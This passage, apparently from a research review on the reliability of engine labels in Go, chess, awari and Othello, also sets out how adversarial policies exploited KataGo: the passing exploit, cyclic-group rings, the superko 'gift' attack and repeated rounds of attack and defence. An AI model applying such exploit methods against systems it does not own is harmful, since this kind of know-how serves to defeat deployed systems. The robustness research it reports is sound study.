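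KataGo failed differently on the modified problem C.11. White has four winning moves, including P9. KataGo began choosing P9 after about 1,600 visits, but with more search it rated P9 lower and switched to the losing move C5. It gave high winning chances to both the winning and the losing moves, so a label saying that White is winning would be correct at any of these budgets, while the best-move label would be right with a small search and wrong with a larger one. Another losing move, D11, had a higher estimated winning chance than C5, but KataGo's final choice also depends on its average value for each move and on a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for how little the search has examined the move.

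Husna and Müller argue that a program understands a position poorly when it gives winning and losing moves similar winning chances. But similar chances indicate this only once the solver has identified the losing moves, because positions with several good moves produce them too.

Leela's search made the same kind of error in chess endings but sometimes recovered with more simulations. Recovery is probably harder in these Go problems because half a point decides the winner at the end, after both players have switched among many regions. A search of 200,000 positions covers only a tiny part of the possible move orders, and for the rest KataGo relies on a network that has not learned the relative values of the moves.

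### How half-point puzzles differ from ordinary play

Mistakes are easier to make in Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems than in ordinary endgames, and more likely to change the winner, so the 73.6% does not mean that KataGo gets a quarter of its endgame moves wrong. White's margin in the problems is half a point, so losing a single point changes the winner. In an ordinary game, one side is often further ahead when the endgame begins, and the same mistake changes only the score. Ordinary endgames also often have one move that is obviously the largest, whereas these problems contain many small moves of nearly equal value, and often only one of them wins.

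KataGo's one-point errors would shift exact-score labels in both close and one-sided games, but they would reverse win-or-loss labels only where the margin is very small. A researcher who collects close endgames because they are interesting would therefore be selecting the positions where win-or-loss labels are most likely to be wrong.

Still, bizarre positions do not easily explain these mistakes. Husna chose the problems partly because they are more practical than those in an earlier test set, where adding one or two meaningless stones caused KataGo to make serious mistakes. Games between strong players are sometimes decided by half a point. We can't tell from the study how often KataGo errs in those games, because most real endgames do not separate cleanly enough for the solver to grade them.

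### Awari: two nearly perfect programs that weren't

Exact values exist for every position that can arise in awari, an African board game. The board has two rows of six pits and 48 stones. On each turn, a player empties one pit, sows its stones one by one into the pits that follow, and captures stones under certain conditions. A player wins by collecting more than 24 stones.

In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) worked backward from the end of the game, as the makers of chess tablebases do, but continued to the starting position. They covered 889 billion positions in 51 hours on 144 processors and found that the game is a draw with perfect play.

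MARVIN and SOFTWARI, two awari programs of world-championship level, played eight games against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. Judged against the database of exact solutions, MARVIN chose a correct move in 82% of cases and SOFTWARI in 87%. The awari community had expected nearly perfect play from both.

These percentages use a stricter standard than the tablebase studies of chess. Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captured stones than the best move, even if it did not change who would win. Their annotated games give the exact score after each mistake, which shows whether the mistake changed the outcome. Of the 388 moves in the eight games, 60 were wrong, and 30 of those changed the outcome, 15 by each program. By the chess standard, each program therefore erred on about 8% of its moves. The other 30 mistakes affected only the margin. For example,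 MARVIN was already losing the second game by 4 stones when it made a move that increased the deficit to 10.

The sample leaves out the easiest part of the game, because both programs had databases for positions with 34 or fewer stones and the organisers stopped each game when it reached that stage. The count does include moves from the programs' opening books, which are lists of moves prepared in advance. Some of these moves were wrong, in places as early as the third move. An opening book stores verdicts, much like an engine-labelled dataset, and here the programs played the wrong moves without checking them.

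Neither program was strong enough to exploit all of the other's errors. In three of the games, both programs held a winning position at some point. MARVIN made 13 wrong moves in the final game but still won it, and took the tournament 4.5 to 3.5. On average, the programs lost about a quarter of a point per move, and Romein and Bal estimated that either would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21.

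The solution confirmed the general expectation that awari is a draw but overturned several beliefs about the openings. Only one reply to the opening move F4 was thought to avoid a loss, but two others also draw. Some openings thought to be draws turned out to lose. Romein (2024) has since made the exact scores freely available in *Awari game score database*, so researchers can use awari to get board-game labels without engine errors.

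### Checkers and Othello: beliefs that held up

In 2007, a University of Alberta team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved checkers, also confirming experts' belief that perfect play leads to a draw. The team examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions in its forward search, out of some 5 × 10²⁰ in the whole game, because proving a draw from the start requires only one adequate reply to each move by the opponent. Discover overstated the result when it reported that the team's program, Chinook, had run through every possible board configuration.

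Chinook's evaluations helped decide where to search, and a wrong one could waste time but not make the final result wrong. The team set a threshold, temporarily treated any score beyond it as a certain win or loss, and completed the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and repeated the work until only proven values remained.

The proof therefore also left some beliefs untested. For one of Black's opening moves, a single short line might have been enough to show that Black cannot force a win. Human analysts and the team's preliminary analysis both judged that line to be winning for Black, so the team proved seven other lines instead. That judgment may be correct, but the proof does not show whether it is.

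Othello provides a more direct check on an engine. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) began with Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares empty and a legal move available, counting mirror images once. Edax evaluated each for 10 seconds on one processor core, and longer if the result was close to a draw. Takizawa used these evaluations to predict the values of 2,587 of the positions, chosen so that the starting position had to be a draw if every prediction was right.

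A modified version of Edax tested the predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. From there the program can search to the end of the game, so its evaluation function affects how long the search takes but not its result. All 2,587 predictions proved correct, and Othello is a draw, as human experts had expected.

This is good evidence for Edax's judgement early in the game, but it doesn't show that Edax's error rate is zero in general. Takizawa chose positions to make the proof short, and where evaluations were tied he favoured positions that appear often in a database of 61,549 human games, so unusual positions were less likely to be selected. The proof also mostly established whether positions were wins, losses or draws, without finding the exact final score.

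To decide which positions with 36 empty squares to solve, Takizawa used quick estimates from Edax's evaluation function, with at most two moves of search. If these turned out wrong, his program had to select more positions. Some positions that appeared clearly won or lost took surprisingly long to solve. He suggests that the evaluation function may make large, systematic errors, especially in positions unlikely to occur in real games, but he did not test this explanation. Much of the computation went into positions where the estimate already gave one side a clear advantage. Takizawa concluded that the proof could not skip such positions, however lopsided the estimate.

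## Why does KataGo misjudge cyclic groups, and has it been fixed?

KataGo's mistakes with cyclic groups can be more serious than its mistakes in the half-point endgames, which lose a point or so and took an exact solver to find. Misjudging a cyclic group can lose KataGo a large part of its stones and the game, and a person who has played Go for a few months could often avoid the mistake.

In Go, stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if that move fills the group's last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing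 some of the stones around it. If it can't survive, players call it dead, and they often don't capture it. When two players race to capture each other's eyeless groups, the group with more liberties usually survives, so judging a group often requires counting liberties.

### A game that KataGo lost

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* includes an expert player's commentary on a game that KataGo lost as Black, using its strongest network of mid-2022 and 1,600 visits per move. Its opponent was an adversarial policy, a program that the research team had trained only to beat KataGo.

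White's opening moves were poor. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance as Black was already above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White started building a small square group in one quarter of the board, which any normal player would call dead. Elsewhere, White played close to the edge and left the centre to Black.

At move 74, White began to use the dead stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounded Black's stones in the upper left. Meanwhile, Black's stones closed around the small white group until they formed a connected ring, with white stones inside it and more outside.

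Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. KataGo missed it, and after move 189 the ring could not be saved. The game went on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovery.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses very late, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings wildly before it collapses. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

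### Training a player to beat one opponent

The team found this weakness without looking for it. They trained the adversary with a method they call victim-play, which is much like KataGo's own training except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

KataGo's search predicts replies as if the opponent chose moves the way KataGo does, which is reasonable in self-play. The adversary's search instead uses two networks, its own and KataGo's. On its own turns, it applies the usual selection rule with its own network's evaluations and probabilities. On KataGo's turns, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy head. If the policy head gives a terrible move a probability of 80%, about four-fifths of the adversary's playouts through that position continue with that move. The search therefore finds ways to punish the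 move, and can steer towards positions where KataGo is likely to go wrong. The adversary must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it doesn't need to see the network's weights.

The adversary's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's own search, so it becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring and didn't, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. A variant that uses more compute also runs a search to predict KataGo's replies, and it found the right move in such cases.

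A network that starts from random play would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little. The team therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. After reaching the strongest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search budget to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's network had only 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40.

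### The passing exploit

The first adversary this method produced won by getting KataGo to pass. In Go, two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The team used Tromp-Taylor rules, which were designed for computers and omit this step. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too. The scattered stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the areas that contained them.

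Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games this way. In a sample of 250 games, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, and it passed and lost in 247 of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

The loss seems to be more than a technicality, although KataGo had won easily by human scoring. Some people suggested that it passed because it had learned, or was set, to play as humans do, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the human-style options were switched off. KataGo's network also receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on almost exactly these rules in a share of its games that its developer put at between a few per cent and 20%.

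KataGo's estimates were wrong under the rules it was given, but they could have been right for the same boards under human scoring. The fifty-move rule in chess raises the same problem. This difference in rules matters little for labels made with search, since this adversary could no longer beat KataGo at 32 visits or more.

The team blocked the passing exploit with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining moves lay inside territory that was safe even if it never played there again. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule made KataGo misplay some sekis, which are standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones. The correct move in a seki may be to pass, but the patched KataGo had to play and lose its stones. The team found the cyclic attack when it repeated the adversary's training against this patched version.

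### More search helps, but not enough

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the matches below. KataGo had the passing patch in the first two rows and not in the last two.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo without the patch lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the patch did not cause the losses. The team estimates that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 playouts a move. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the overall decline with more search is clear.

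Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute the team estimates was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary still plays Go at a novice's level against people. It ranked around 17 kyu on the Go server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public.

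The team also tested whether more search would correct particular mistakes. From each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, their expert chose the last position it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

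The adversary apparently adapted to deeper search by setting its traps earlier. In 25 games against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games with less search.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

The adversary also won some games against Go programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. These rates are low, but the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and the best human players almost never beat these programs.

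A human could adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. He let the program surround a small group of his stones, surrounded the resulting ring, and secured the capture before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which ran a customised KataGo. He also beat that bot after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

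Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. So if several of these programs give the same evaluation of a cyclic group, that is weak evidence that the evaluation is correct.

### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu, KataGo's creator, believes that networks of this type learn a faulty way of judging whether a group is safe. He gave this explanation in a forum post under his username, lightvector, which is reproduced in *Ars Technica article about go*. In his account, which he calls an oversimplification, the network starts somewhere on the group, follows the stones in every direction and adds up the liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. Because a ring has no ends, the network keeps counting the same liberties.

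Suppose a ring has five liberties and the stones around it have eight. The ring should lose the capturing race, but a count that goes around it twice gives it ten liberties, so it appears to be winning.

Wu estimates that the faulty method works for more than 99.9% of the data in natural games. Even where it should fail, the group often survives for other reasons. For example, a false eye is an enclosed point whose surrounding stones connect only through that point, so the opponent can capture some of them and destroy the eye. If those stones also connect the long way round a ring, the eye becomes real. Self-play therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu adds that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero also had great trouble with cyclic groups when he tested them a couple of years earlier. The misjudgement was therefore known before the attack, but nobody had shown that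 a player could create such positions at will.

The explanation fits what happens in the games, but it remains a hypothesis. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* comes closest to testing it, with a study of KataGo's activations, the numbers that its network computes between input and output. The researchers made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the safety of every group and the best next move were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

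The largest differences inside the network were in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26, and they extended across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. The effect disappeared when they changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

This is good evidence that the network reacts to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly, since a network that treated every large ring as safe might produce much the same differences. The researchers also caution that the problem may start before layer 26, because the networks with and without the extra training begin to differ clearly around layer 21. A more direct test of Wu's idea would be to keep the ring, vary its number of liberties, and check whether KataGo's evaluation changes as the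 idea predicts.

### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

From December 2022, Wu had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from cyclic positions. He chose these from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. He had addressed an earlier weakness similarly, by adding variations of a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger.

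This worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. But the researchers then continued training the adversary against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but on the side of the board instead of in the corner.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The table shows the results of newly trained adversaries, with the May 2023 result for comparison. Training cost is the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a share of the compute used to train the network under attack.

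| Network under attack | KataGo-style visits per move | Type of attack | Training cost | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 9% | 56% |
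| After nine rounds of defence | 512 | cyclic, new adversary | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 467% | 78% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. But after only 293 more GPU-days of training, another adversary beat the May network most of the time by using a larger, more oblong ring. Pelrine found this version of the attack fairly easy to imitate and used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

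People see these rings as variations on one idea, and the defence is always to capture the small group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. But KataGo seems to learn each variation separately.

The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The KataGo project also began releasing larger, stronger networks that month, but attacking them would have required changes to the researchers' modified version of KataGo. The results show that the flaw remained in May 2024, but not whether later training has removed it.

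### The gift exploit

The gift attack on the December 2023 network relies on the superko rule, not on a ring of stones. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the position so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo cannot recapture.

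The mistake is strange, because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would gain nothing even if the rule didn't exist. More search helps more here than against cyclic attacks. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could make the attack work at one visit but not at 256 or 512. He had to make the gift attractive enough for KataGo to consider, without making KataGo search that part of the board deeply enough to find the refutation.

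### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since training against a fixed attack had worked, Tseng and colleagues repeated the process. They trained the 2022 network against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and continued for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve the network's general strength.

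At 256 visits, each new network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, and the final network could beat all the earlier adversaries. It still lost 42% of its games to the adversary trained in the ninth round, even at 65,536 visits. Two new adversaries, trained without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds, beat it 81% and 91% of the time at 512 visits. These two rarely won at 4,096 visits, so the defence made new attacks harder to find.

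Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, while learning to defend against them took only 282. The researchers think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to produce them.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's main networks in these studies are convolutional. Each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a large group passes across the board layer by layer. Wu suggested this might lead a network to learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly within a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play to see whether it had the same weakness.

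Their program reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits and, with 65,536, won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program's one loss to a professional came from the Flying Dagger opening, which Wu had added to KataGo's training by hand but which was missing from this program's training.

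The result is strong evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the flaw. The researchers acknowledge that it may not apply to every transformer, because theirs had only 16 layers and much less training than KataGo. They think self-play is a likely cause, because neither side exploits the weakness.

As the transformer improved at Go, it lost more often to the original adversary. The earlier study reported something similar in KataGo. One attack that beat the 2022 network without search worked less well against a much older, weaker network, apparently because the weaker network made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group.

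### How exploitable is KataGo?

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain from a player's mistakes. For a player π, it is

$$\text{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

where u(σ, π) is the average result of opponent σ against π, and v is the result that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, let the players alternate colours, and rule out draws. Then v is 0.5, because one colour wins with perfect play and each player has that colour half the time. On this scale, the adversary's 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

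This is a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more often. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for some small games, but Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares its method with two other ways of finding a lower bound. Lisý and Bowling (2017) used search to find strong replies in some variants of poker, but their method relies on shortcuts specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed approximate best response and tried it on a reproduction of AlphaZero playing Go. Like the attack on KataGo, it trains an opponent whose search uses the target's own policy. That opponent won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

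That target was probably weaker than KataGo, but the program is private, so nobody can test this directly. Indirect comparisons place it anywhere from the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best humans. The KataGo result is therefore clearer evidence that a superhuman program can be highly exploitable.

A failed attack doesn't show that a program is safe. One of the new adversaries trained against the nine-round network won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, a high search budget, but the ninth-round adversary beat the same network 59% of the time at that setting.

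An engine can also be highly exploitable while rarely making mistakes. It could play perfectly except for one blunder, in a position that an opponent can always reach. The best opponent would win every game, with one colour because that colour wins under perfect play, and with the other by heading for the blunder. The engine's exploitability would be 0.5, the maximum, although almost every label it produced would be correct.

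### What a lost game proves about labels

In the game described earlier, most of KataGo's confident estimates were correct as labels, because Black would have won with best play until move 189. The label "Black is winning" became wrong only when the ring could no longer be saved, and it stayed wrong until KataGo's estimate fell sharply.

The capture came six to eight moves on average after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, so a lost game of 300 moves may contain only a handful of positions labeled with the wrong winner. The gap can be longer, and in one of Pelrine's games it was about forty moves. A lost game also contains at least one wrong best-move label, at the position where KataGo makes the losing move.

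These labels rest on an expert's judgement of when the ring was lost, which is weaker than a tablebase's proof but relatively easy to check, because the capture usually follows within a few moves. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a simpler case on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, their transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials. When they swapped one stone and broke the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With the ring intact and 2,048 visits, it was 6.5%, so modest extra search corrected the label here.

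In another constructed position, from the first study, a simple argument shows that Black can win. Several black groups are separated by gaps. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any pair. Eventually all the black groups join and capture a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

None of these cases gives an error rate for ordinary positions. If Wu's figure of 99.9% is about right, his faulty counting method would fail in fewer than 100 of 100,000 positions from natural games, and some of those labels would be correct anyway. But that figure is a developer's rough estimate and applies only to natural games. A dataset with many constructed positions, or with games by people who have learned the attack, could contain far more cyclic groups.

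Adversarial training also misses many errors. A beginner-level adversary falls so far behind KataGo that it can win only if KataGo makes an enormous blunder, so its training does little to reward finding smaller errors. It would be unlikely to discover the half-point mistakes that the Alberta solver found.

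## What does disagreement between versions, search depths and engines reveal?

Adversarial training finds only errors large enough to make an engine lose a game in which it was far ahead. Comparing two engine answers for the same position takes much less computation and can expose smaller errors. The answers can come from two versions of an engine, two search budgets or two different engines. If one answer is "White wins" and the other is "draw", we know at least one is wrong without needing a solver or an expert.

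### When a new version changes the answer

KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board hold the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. In 2026 their maintainer published an edition with about 70% more data than the 2024 one and described the changes in *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026). The great majority of the opening lines that the old edition treated as draws are still draws in the new one. (Go can end in a draw if White's compensation for moving second is a whole number of points.) For many inferior moves, the estimated winning chance has shifted closer to 0% or 100% with deeper search.

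Many positions flipped from winning to losing between the old and new editions of the book. All of these seem to lie fairly deep in the book, and the maintainer knows of no major line that the new edition refuted. Many of the larger swings involved moves that the old edition had rated close to a draw but several percentage points below the preferred move. Others involved moves whose estimated score in points looked worse. The old numbers were therefore some indication of where errors were likely. One move went the other way, from apparently losing to a doubtful draw.

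The maintainer doesn't say how many reversals there were, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. A reversal also doesn't prove that the new edition is right. The announcement suggests investigating a reversal by playing the two books against each other. The book that gives Black the higher winning chance chooses Black's moves, and the other book chooses White's. They eventually reach the position where the disagreement began, which often contains a concrete tactic that a person can examine.

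Stockfish's evaluations have also changed between versions. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) reanalyses a game that AlphaZero won as White against Stockfish 8, running several versions of Stockfish for a few minutes each on an ordinary office computer. The scores below are in pawns, and positive numbers favour White.

| Position | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 12 | Stockfish 14 |
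|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame, White a pawn down | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Later endgame, White a pawn down | 0.00 | +0.25 | +1.04 | +1.12 |

The largest jump, 0.79 pawns in the endgame, came between versions 11 and 12, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. Version 12 examined fewer positions per second than version 11 (about 4.6 million, compared with 7.5 million), so the new evaluation function explains the jump better than deeper search does.

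In another position from the same game, Stockfish 8, 11 and 12 all moved a rook to a8. Stockfish 14 rated that move a blunder, with a score of +1.00 for White, and preferred moving the rook to d8. Anyone who had checked Stockfish 8's move with the next two versions in Klein's test would have found that both agreed with it.

White's win in the game makes the later scores more believable, but nobody has proved the value of any of these positions. The scores also predate the present scale, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, so +1.12 doesn't translate directly into "win" or "draw". The positions are also a poor sample for estimating how often versions differ. A grandmaster had picked the two in the table because Stockfish 8 misjudged them, and Klein found the rook move by looking for its biggest mistake.

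### Plaskett's puzzle

A longer search can also reverse an engine's evaluation of a position. Gijs van Breukelen composed the best-known example, an endgame with White to move and win. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, ran Stockfish 14 on the puzzle using a 2.8 GHz desktop processor. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, the engine scored the position at −2.84, a large advantage for Black, and its top five moves did not include the winning one. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it scored the position at +3.99 and ranked the winning move, a knight check on f6, first, while every other move still lost. A researcher who allowed one minute per position, which is generous for a large dataset, would have recorded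 this win for White as a loss.

Stockfish's pruning delays its discovery of the solution. White's third move in the solution is a bishop check that lets Black's king capture a knight. Stockfish searches the most promising-looking moves first and the later ones less deeply, a technique called late move reductions. Maharaj and colleagues think the bishop check probably comes near the end of the list, because other moves leave White with more material. A shallow search after the check shows only that White has lost a knight without compensation, so it doesn't trigger a deeper search.

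If the engine takes three half-moves off its search after such a move, a search with a nominal depth of 30 reaches only as far along that line as a depth-27 search without reductions. In the original puzzle, White wins but Black can avoid mate. With a black knight moved to h8, White can force mate in 15 moves. That mate is just 30 half-moves deep, but Stockfish found it only at depth 37.

These depths come from a search for the five best lines, which is slower than a search for one, so an ordinary analysis might find the move at a different depth. But with enough time, the engine searches the lines it had skipped or searched less deeply, because reductions matter less as the depth grows and Stockfish applies some other kinds of pruning only up to a certain depth.

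The developers accept such delays in exchange for stronger play. A TalkChess thread, *Mate in 3* (2024), discusses a position in which Stockfish 17 reportedly needed seven minutes to find a mate in three. Rasmus Althoff, a participant, points out that developers tune pruning to increase the engine's score in games. A rule that saves time in thousands of ordinary positions can raise that score even if it makes the engine overlook a win in a rare one.

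Deeper search also revises labels in ordinary datasets, though less dramatically. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested six language models on positions that Stockfish had scored at depth 12. One position was scored at −637 centipawns, but at depth 18 Stockfish found a forced mate in eight for Black. Two of the models had given scores that meant mate, which look like errors against the depth-12 label but agree with the deeper search. A win-or-loss label would not have changed, because Black is winning at both depths.

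Extreme scores in a dataset need more caution than averages. Chess960 is a form of chess with 960 possible starting arrangements of the back-row pieces. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), some arrangements appeared to give White a large advantage at a search depth of 10. By depth 40, the highest scores clustered around +0.79, and none of the top three arrangements at depth 10 were still in the top three at depth 20. This is partly a selection effect. If every score contains some error, the highest of 960 scores probably includes a large error in White's favour, so a researcher who selects the most lopsided positions from a shallow analysis is also selecting for large errors. Averages over all the arrangements were much more stable.

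### Fortresses

Fortresses show why a stable score doesn't prove that an engine is right. A fortress is a defensive setup that holds a draw against a large material advantage because the stronger side's pieces cannot get in.

A person can prove such a draw without looking ahead to the end of the game, by describing a set of positions in which the defender can answer any move by the attacker with one that leads back into the set. The defender can then stay in the set forever and never be mated. An engine's search instead follows lines to a certain depth and evaluates the final positions, where the attacker still has the extra material.

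*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) includes a position from Mark Dvoretsky's *Endgame Manual* in which White can capture Black's queen with a knight, as all the leading engines of the time did. Black recaptures and, after a few pawn moves, has only a bishop against White's queen, but the queen can't break through. The engine Rybka scored the resulting fortress between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour at every depth from 2 to 20. A researcher who doubled the depth to check this evaluation would have got practically the same number and still mislabelled a draw as a win for White.

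According to Dvoretsky, White could have won by not capturing the queen and instead bringing the king to a4 and a knight to b3 to win a pawn. So the label "White wins" is correct before the capture, but the best-move label is wrong, because capturing the queen gives up the win.

Neural networks have not eliminated the problem. In a game against Stockfish in April 2025, Leela gave up its queen on move 47 to set up a fortress that, according to The Spectator, humans could readily see but Stockfish could not. Stockfish sacrificed its rooks from move 83 on to try to break in, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. *Diversifying AI* (2023), which examined variations on a blocked position by the physicist Roger Penrose, suggests that Stockfish handles such positions better when it can calculate the relevant lines than when it would have to recognise a pattern.

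The LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* explains that Stockfish rates such a fortress as winning until a draw under the fifty-move rule comes within reach of its search. The same arrangement of pieces could then be labelled "win" early in the game and "draw" forty moves later, although it was a draw all along. One reason the developers haven't fixed this, according to the post, is that every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of test games, and fortresses are too rare for detecting them to have been worth the extra complexity.

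Guid and Bratko proposed using the flat score as a warning. In a won position, an engine usually finds more progress as it searches deeper, so its score should rise. They tested the engines Rybka and Houdini 1.5a on twelve fortresses from Dvoretsky's book. In all twelve, both engines' scores stayed practically the same beyond some depth.

The test included no matching set of won positions, so it doesn't show how often the warning would be false. Guid and Bratko's own examples suggest that false warnings happen. An older version, Rybka 2.1c, scored every won position with king and rook against king at exactly 4.92 pawns from depth 4 upwards. The engine then moved aimlessly, and at depth 10 it failed to mate within fifty moves in 19 of 100 games, even though the positions were wins.

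In another example, White seems unable to get past Black's pawns and the scores are flat, but White can win by sacrificing two of its last three pawns. In its normal mode, Rybka did not choose the first sacrifice even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it ranked the sacrifice first at depth 17. This takes much longer, but it can find a move that the normal search neglects. A flat score is therefore a good reason to re-examine a position, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the label should be "win" or "draw".

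### How often the chosen move changes

Heinz (1999) measured how often an engine finds a new best move when it searches one half-move deeper. For his program DarkThought and for Crafty, another program, this still happened in about 16% of searches at depths of 11 to 14. In between 30% and 50% of those cases, the program had not ranked the new move first at any earlier depth. *The law of diminishing returns* (Schröder 2002) gives a much lower figure for Schröder's program Rebel. Rebel kept a running count, and from depth 16 onwards it found a new best move less than 2% of the time.

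The slightly greater depth can't easily explain such a large difference, but the choice of positions might. Rebel's count covered whatever depths it reached, and engines reach great depths soonest in simple positions, where the best move is often obvious. Neither figure applies to current engines, which prune so heavily that a nominal depth of 16 no longer means the same thing.

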